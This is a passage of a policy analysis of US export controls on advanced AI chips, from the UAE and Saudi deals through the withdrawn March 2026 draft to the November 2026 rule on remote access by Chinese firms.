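The oldest objection is that China will get the chips or the use of them. A source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers were already moving AI chips to China through the UAE, among other countries. G42 promised to remove Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments, but a fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon took them over, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024). Some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would break with China completely. Some Trump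 officials thought the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions and that the United States had received too little for raising the number of chips to 500,000.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips, and that the policy "boxes China out of the Middle East". American ownership is a good answer to concerns about physical smuggling, since Microsoft has little reason to let anyone smuggle its own servers. It is a weaker answer to concerns about remote access, because preventing misuse there depends on how well each company checks its customers.

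The second assumes that Huawei could have taken the business. Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering the UAE only a few thousand chips of an older model, plus remote access to better systems in China. Some Trump officials took this as a sign that there was no need to hurry, while Sacks and others saw it as a reason to move faster.

After the July 2026 rule, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the criticism as "inaccurate" and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). By contrast, a Just Security article finds no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia.

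Other critics object to the size of the Abu Dhabi campus. Officials and members of Congress asked why the United States should help build one of the world's largest AI sites abroad. The administration's main answer is matching investment, and under the White House wording the American side would be at least as large. But matching does not limit how much of its own computing power an American company moves to the Gulf, or protect that computing power from a foreign government or war.

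Press reports have also linked the deal to the business interests of Trump's family and associates. Before the November approvals, Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of G42, which was to receive the chips, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, according to Just Security. Just Security suggests that these ties "may also have helped" the UAE win the July 2026 rule. The order of events does not show that the investment influenced either decision, and the administration had other motives, including Emirati investment and, by 2026, support in the war with Iran. But outsiders cannot check the terms of the November approvals to see whether G42 got favourable treatment.

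### Deliveries and the war with Iran

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than the 2025 announcements suggested. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. The UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed in May 2026 that a "first batch" of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE, but gave no number. Just Security reports that this was all G42 had received before the July rule. That excludes American companies' shipments. Microsoft's licence figures show how many chips it was allowed to send, but not how many it had installed.

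In the May 2025 *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the ambassador said he expected 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus to come online in 2026. The embassy later raised this figure to 500 megawatts, a tenth of the planned total, and said construction was under way. Neither statement establishes that any of the campus was running by late 2026.

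Iran used drones and missiles to attack data centres in the UAE and Bahrain early in the war that the United States and Israel began against it in February 2026. When Just Security published its analysis in July, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, and Iranian missiles had just hit the company's Bahrain sites again. Satellite images suggested that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing.

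Just Security also modelled how the war would affect returns on data centres. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect, slightly less than in the United States. The model assumed a six-month delay, 10% higher construction costs excluding computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending. Returns in the UAE would then probably fall below American ones. The result depends on how long the fighting lasts, but it suggests that cheap energy and fast construction may no longer be enough to attract private investors.

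The war also helped the UAE in Washington. BIS cited Emirati support for the American campaign as a reason for the July rule, which made chips easier to buy at a time when data centres were becoming riskier to build.

### What a general rule could copy

The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), like some other supporters of the Gulf approvals, saw them as a precedent from the start. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to become the template for comparable countries. But the terms suited two governments that already needed licences for American chips and had unusually large sums to invest. Matching is proportional, so a small buyer would owe a small amount, but some governments would still find it harder to pay than others. The UAE's state funds already invest heavily abroad and can direct some of that money to American data centres at little cost. A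 government that has to borrow to build its first AI data centre would need to borrow again for the American one.

The deals were also slow. Six months passed between the UAE agreement and the first approval for an Emirati company, even with the president's support and only a few large buyers. Commerce would have struggled to repeat this with dozens of governments. Other countries could not just adopt the Gulf terms, because the most important security conditions were in unpublished licences. Even the two Gulf partners were treated differently, since the July 2026 exemption covered only the UAE.

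The procedure in that exemption for adding companies to the list would be the easiest part to generalise. Any company in the UAE may apply, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. This is much simpler than ordinary licensing, but it gives the Defense and Energy departments no formal vote. BIS says the decision will depend on national security, foreign policy, and the applicant's ability and record in complying with export rules. It does not list investment in the United States as a criterion.

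## The 2026 worldwide draft, its withdrawal and the rule now in force

Nine months after promising a replacement, Commerce sent a draft to other agencies for review. A notice of the draft, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", appeared on 26 February 2026 on the website of the White House office that reviews regulations. According to Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House*, the draft was 129 pages long and was the sixth version BIS had written. It would have required a licence for nearly every export of advanced AI chips, to allies as well as rivals, with obligations that increased with the number of chips.

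### What the draft reportedly required

Bloomberg first reported the draft on 5 March. Alper and Nellis, of Reuters, published a report the same day describing a document they had seen. The two accounts agree on the overall design but differ on when the buyer's government would have to get involved.

| Number of chips | Reuters | Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Could need a licence, with an exemption if the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer runs software that stops them being linked into a cluster | Fairly simple review, with some exemptions |
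| Up to 100,000 | Government-to-government assurances | Clearance from the US before applying for a licence |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials | Same as the row above |
| Above 200,000 | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees | Security promises from the buyer's government and matching investment |

Bloomberg described the thresholds in terms of GB300s owned by one company in one country, while Reuters referred only to "chips". Reuters also put the last threshold at 200,000 or more.

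The disagreement affects how many governments would have had to negotiate. Just Security estimates that 35,000 GB300s fill a 100-megawatt data centre, so 200,000 would need nearly 600 megawatts. Few countries have a project that large, so on Bloomberg's account Washington would have needed agreements with only a handful of governments. On Reuters' account, a government might have had to give assurances for a much smaller data centre, and dozens of governments could have been in talks with Commerce. The reporters may have seen different versions of the draft, or read the same passages differently.

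The Reuters and Bloomberg reports also differ on the conditions for the largest purchases. Reuters described investment and security guarantees as alternatives, so a country might have met the requirement without investing in the United States. Bloomberg reported that both would be required. On either account, the 35,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 in November 2025 would have been too few to trigger the investment condition, although the UAE had promised matching investment.

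Under the AI Diffusion Rule, buyers could split an order among shell companies. The conditions on small purchases would also have made this less useful, because training a large model requires thousands of chips working together. If software prevented the chips from forming a cluster, a buyer using a hundred shell companies with 1,000 chips each could not have combined them into a supercomputer. The effect would have depended largely on whether buyers could disable the software.

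The draft was stricter than the Biden rule for close allies but potentially looser for everyone else. A French company would have needed a licence for purchases that the Biden rule left unlimited. But neither news report mentioned an upper limit in the draft, and an order of 200,000 GB300s would exceed the 5.06 billion TPP that the Biden rule would have allowed one vetted company in a second-tier country by 2027. A GB300 performs roughly 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of at least 40,000 (its 4-bit arithmetic would produce a higher score), so the order would total at least 8 billion.

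The document Reuters saw did not cover model weights and left existing restrictions on countries such as Russia unchanged. The administration had agreed in December 2025 to let China buy Nvidia's second-best AI chips, though security requirements had held up shipments.

### The dispute and the withdrawal

Commerce confirmed on 5 March that officials were discussing new rules. It said the rules would formalise the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and would not resemble Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" framework.

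The White House was less supportive. A senior official told Axios that the draft "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" or the administration's policy of encouraging exports of American AI technology. Another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". That description is hard to reconcile with a sixth version that had already left Commerce, a step that requires Lutnick's signature. An industry source called the draft "diffusion 2.0".

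Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had been a national security official in the Biden administration. He told Alper and Nellis that the rule could help stop chips from reaching China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he considered the worldwide licence requirement "overly broad" and worried that the administration meant to use it as leverage over allies.

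The risk that smugglers will switch countries is a reason to require licences worldwide, but not to ask for investment in the United States. Paying for a data centre in Texas does not make chips less likely to be diverted from the same owner's data centre in France. If diversion was the concern, Commerce could have required monitoring and inspections everywhere and left investment to trade negotiators.

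The other agencies had until 12 March to respond, and Commerce withdrew the draft the next day. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) noted that the official notice gave no reason. A US official told Reuters that "this supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft" and that the reported discussions had been preliminary. A former official told Freifeld that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration over how to lead in AI while protecting national security. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* later attributed the withdrawal to opposition from the American AI industry.

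The last two explanations can both be true, since companies that disliked the draft had allies in the White House. The comments to Axios a week earlier are the best evidence for the former official's view, which was otherwise an informed guess.

### The turn to remote access

By August 2026, officials were working on a narrower problem. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips were renting them in other countries, which was generally legal. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. A data centre in Singapore could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that it could not have shipped to that company.

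Stanciuc (2026) reported on 7 August, in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, that a US agency was mapping these rentals after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, drew attention to them. Later that month, The Information published *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access to Chips*. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of that report, the planned rule would target access through Thailand and Singapore, and Commerce might show it to trade groups as early as September.

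Tom's Hardware also noted doubts about whether Commerce had the authority to issue such a rule. Some in Congress shared those doubts. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which he argued the existing controls on physical exports did not cover. The House had passed the bill by the time the rule came out, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report.

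The same report gives some background to the focus on Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in the region, including in Malaysia, and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Renting out chips in Malaysia was lawful, but a company with many Chinese customers and many chips near China also has opportunities to smuggle them into the country.

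### The control on data centres

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule in mid-November, and it took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule does not treat renting out a chip as an export. Because it controls chips rather than cloud services, it may be easier to defend against the argument that Commerce has no power over remote access.

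A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, or at most 300 GB300s, and is less than half of what the Biden rule let an ordinary second-tier buyer import each year without a licence.

The control also covers later changes in how a data centre uses its chips. Suppose a Norwegian company buys 5,000 GB300s for European customers and two years later agrees to rent 400 of them to a Chinese AI developer. Those 400 chips total at least 16 million TPP, so the company needs a licence before it provides the service. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to an owner that had no part in the original export. The control also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, although US export rules often exempt foreign products with little American content.

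An operator also can't avoid the threshold by splitting one customer's work among several of its sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" that share work and data over a network. It is less clear what would stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Training one large model on chips scattered this way would be difficult, but the company could still use them to run finished models.

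The control exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS says these do not pose the same threat. A Chinese video app could rent thousands of chips abroad to rank its videos, but the control would apply if it used them to train a language model. The same chips can do both, so the data centre has to find out what its customer is using them for.

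Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "contestable". Operators had reason to think that BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 allowed the arrangements.

The restrictions apply according to where the customer has its headquarters, even if the data centre is in France or Japan. Some press coverage misread this, including *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), which described the restrictions as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

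### Licences for five more countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Commerce had drafted controls on Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025 but had not issued them. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system or bans on individual companies.

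Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need these licences, provided that the exporter reports the shipments. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, says the reports are monthly and that the first reporting cycle began on 1 December. Microsoft can expand a data centre in Malaysia without applying to BIS for a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply. This exclusion is the part of the rule closest to Lutnick's idea, in his June 2025 testimony, of selling chips to allies through approved American operators. American companies are still subject to the control on serving Chinese customers.

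The rule also affects chip factories. A factory must already presume that an advanced chip it makes for an outside designer is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways a factory could show this is not the case when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This is meant to make it harder for companies from countries such as China to have their own advanced chips made in third countries.

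### What BIS rescinded and what it kept

The November rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. On 26 August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still included instructions for licence applicants on calculating TPP for countries with a national allocation.

According to Gayed, BIS deleted the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the licence exemptions for first-tier companies and small orders, and the programme for vetted data centres. The older country-group requirements are back in the text.

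Morrison Foerster identifies two provisions that survived. One is a licence exception for advanced chips that companies ship abroad for manufacturing, which helps because designers, factories and packaging plants are often in different countries. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. This rule lets the United States control chips made abroad if they depend on American technology. Nvidia's chips are made mostly in Taiwan, and without the rule's worldwide reach Commerce would have much less control over those that never pass through the United States.

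The rule tightened the controls that companies actually faced on 18 November. Gayed calls it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, which is true of the text, but BIS had never enforced the quotas that the rule deleted.

BIS's summary describes the rule as formalising the rescission announced in May 2025. It does not mention government-to-government agreements, matching investment, a further replacement or the "much simpler rule" that BIS had promised at the time of that announcement. It refers to governments mainly as possible targets of penalties. A country that wants to avoid the new licence requirement has a reason to police its data centres, but the summary sets out no terms for it to negotiate.

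The rule could still change. BIS cited the Export Control Reform Act in issuing it without first asking for comments, but is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important subjects in the comments.

### Who wrote the rule, and reactions to it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House. (An executive order told agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes the response of a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations,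 a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

BIS did not explain why it included the statement. It may have wanted to distance itself from the contents, or to show that the White House supported this rule after disowning the March draft. BIS had written six versions of a worldwide replacement, but it did not write the rule that took effect. Commerce still issued that rule and will have to process the licences.

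In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), Representative Moolenaar called the rule "an important step" and said it would help protect America's lead in AI. The rule addressed his June 2025 request for limits on Chinese remote access. BIS's summary does not include two other items from his list: chips that report their location and a cap on how much computing power American cloud companies keep overseas.

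### One order under three sets of rules

Suppose a company in the UAE and a company in France each order 150,000 GB300s for a data centre in their own country. Both companies are locally owned and have no Chinese customers. Each order comes to at least 6 billion TPP, the equivalent of about 380,000 H100s.

| Rules | UAE company | French company |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | At most about 126,000 of the chips by 2027, and only as a vetted company | All 150,000, after signing a certificate |
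| March draft, according to Reuters | Licence, probably with government assurances and possible US visits | Same |
| March draft, according to Bloomberg | Clearance from the US, then a licence | Same |
| November rule | Licence, unless the company is on BIS's July 2026 list | No licence |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the UAE company could not have obtained the whole order. Even if the UAE had given the assurances that doubled its national cap, the order would have been nearly four times the doubled cap. Vetted status would have let the company import more, but still not the whole order, and would have depended on an arrangement between the two governments. France was in the first tier, so the French company could have imported the chips without a numerical limit.

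The March draft would formally have treated the two companies alike. Reuters did not say which duties applied between 100,000 and 200,000 chips, but its account suggests that France would have had to give assurances, as the UAE did. By Bloomberg's account, neither government would have had to take part. Neither order was large enough to trigger the investment condition, but if either company had later expanded to 210,000 chips, its government could have faced a demand for investment in American data centres.

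Under the November rule, the French company needs no licence unless it agrees to rent more than 12 million TPP (the equivalent of at most 300 of its 150,000 chips) to Chinese companies for anything other than recommender systems. If the UAE company is G42 or its subsidiary Core42, it can import chips without a licence until April 2027 under the exemption of July 2026. Any other Emirati company has to apply for one, assuming that the November rule left the July provisions intact. Commerce may still consider Emirati investment in the United States when it decides, but that expectation comes from the bilateral agreement of May 2025.
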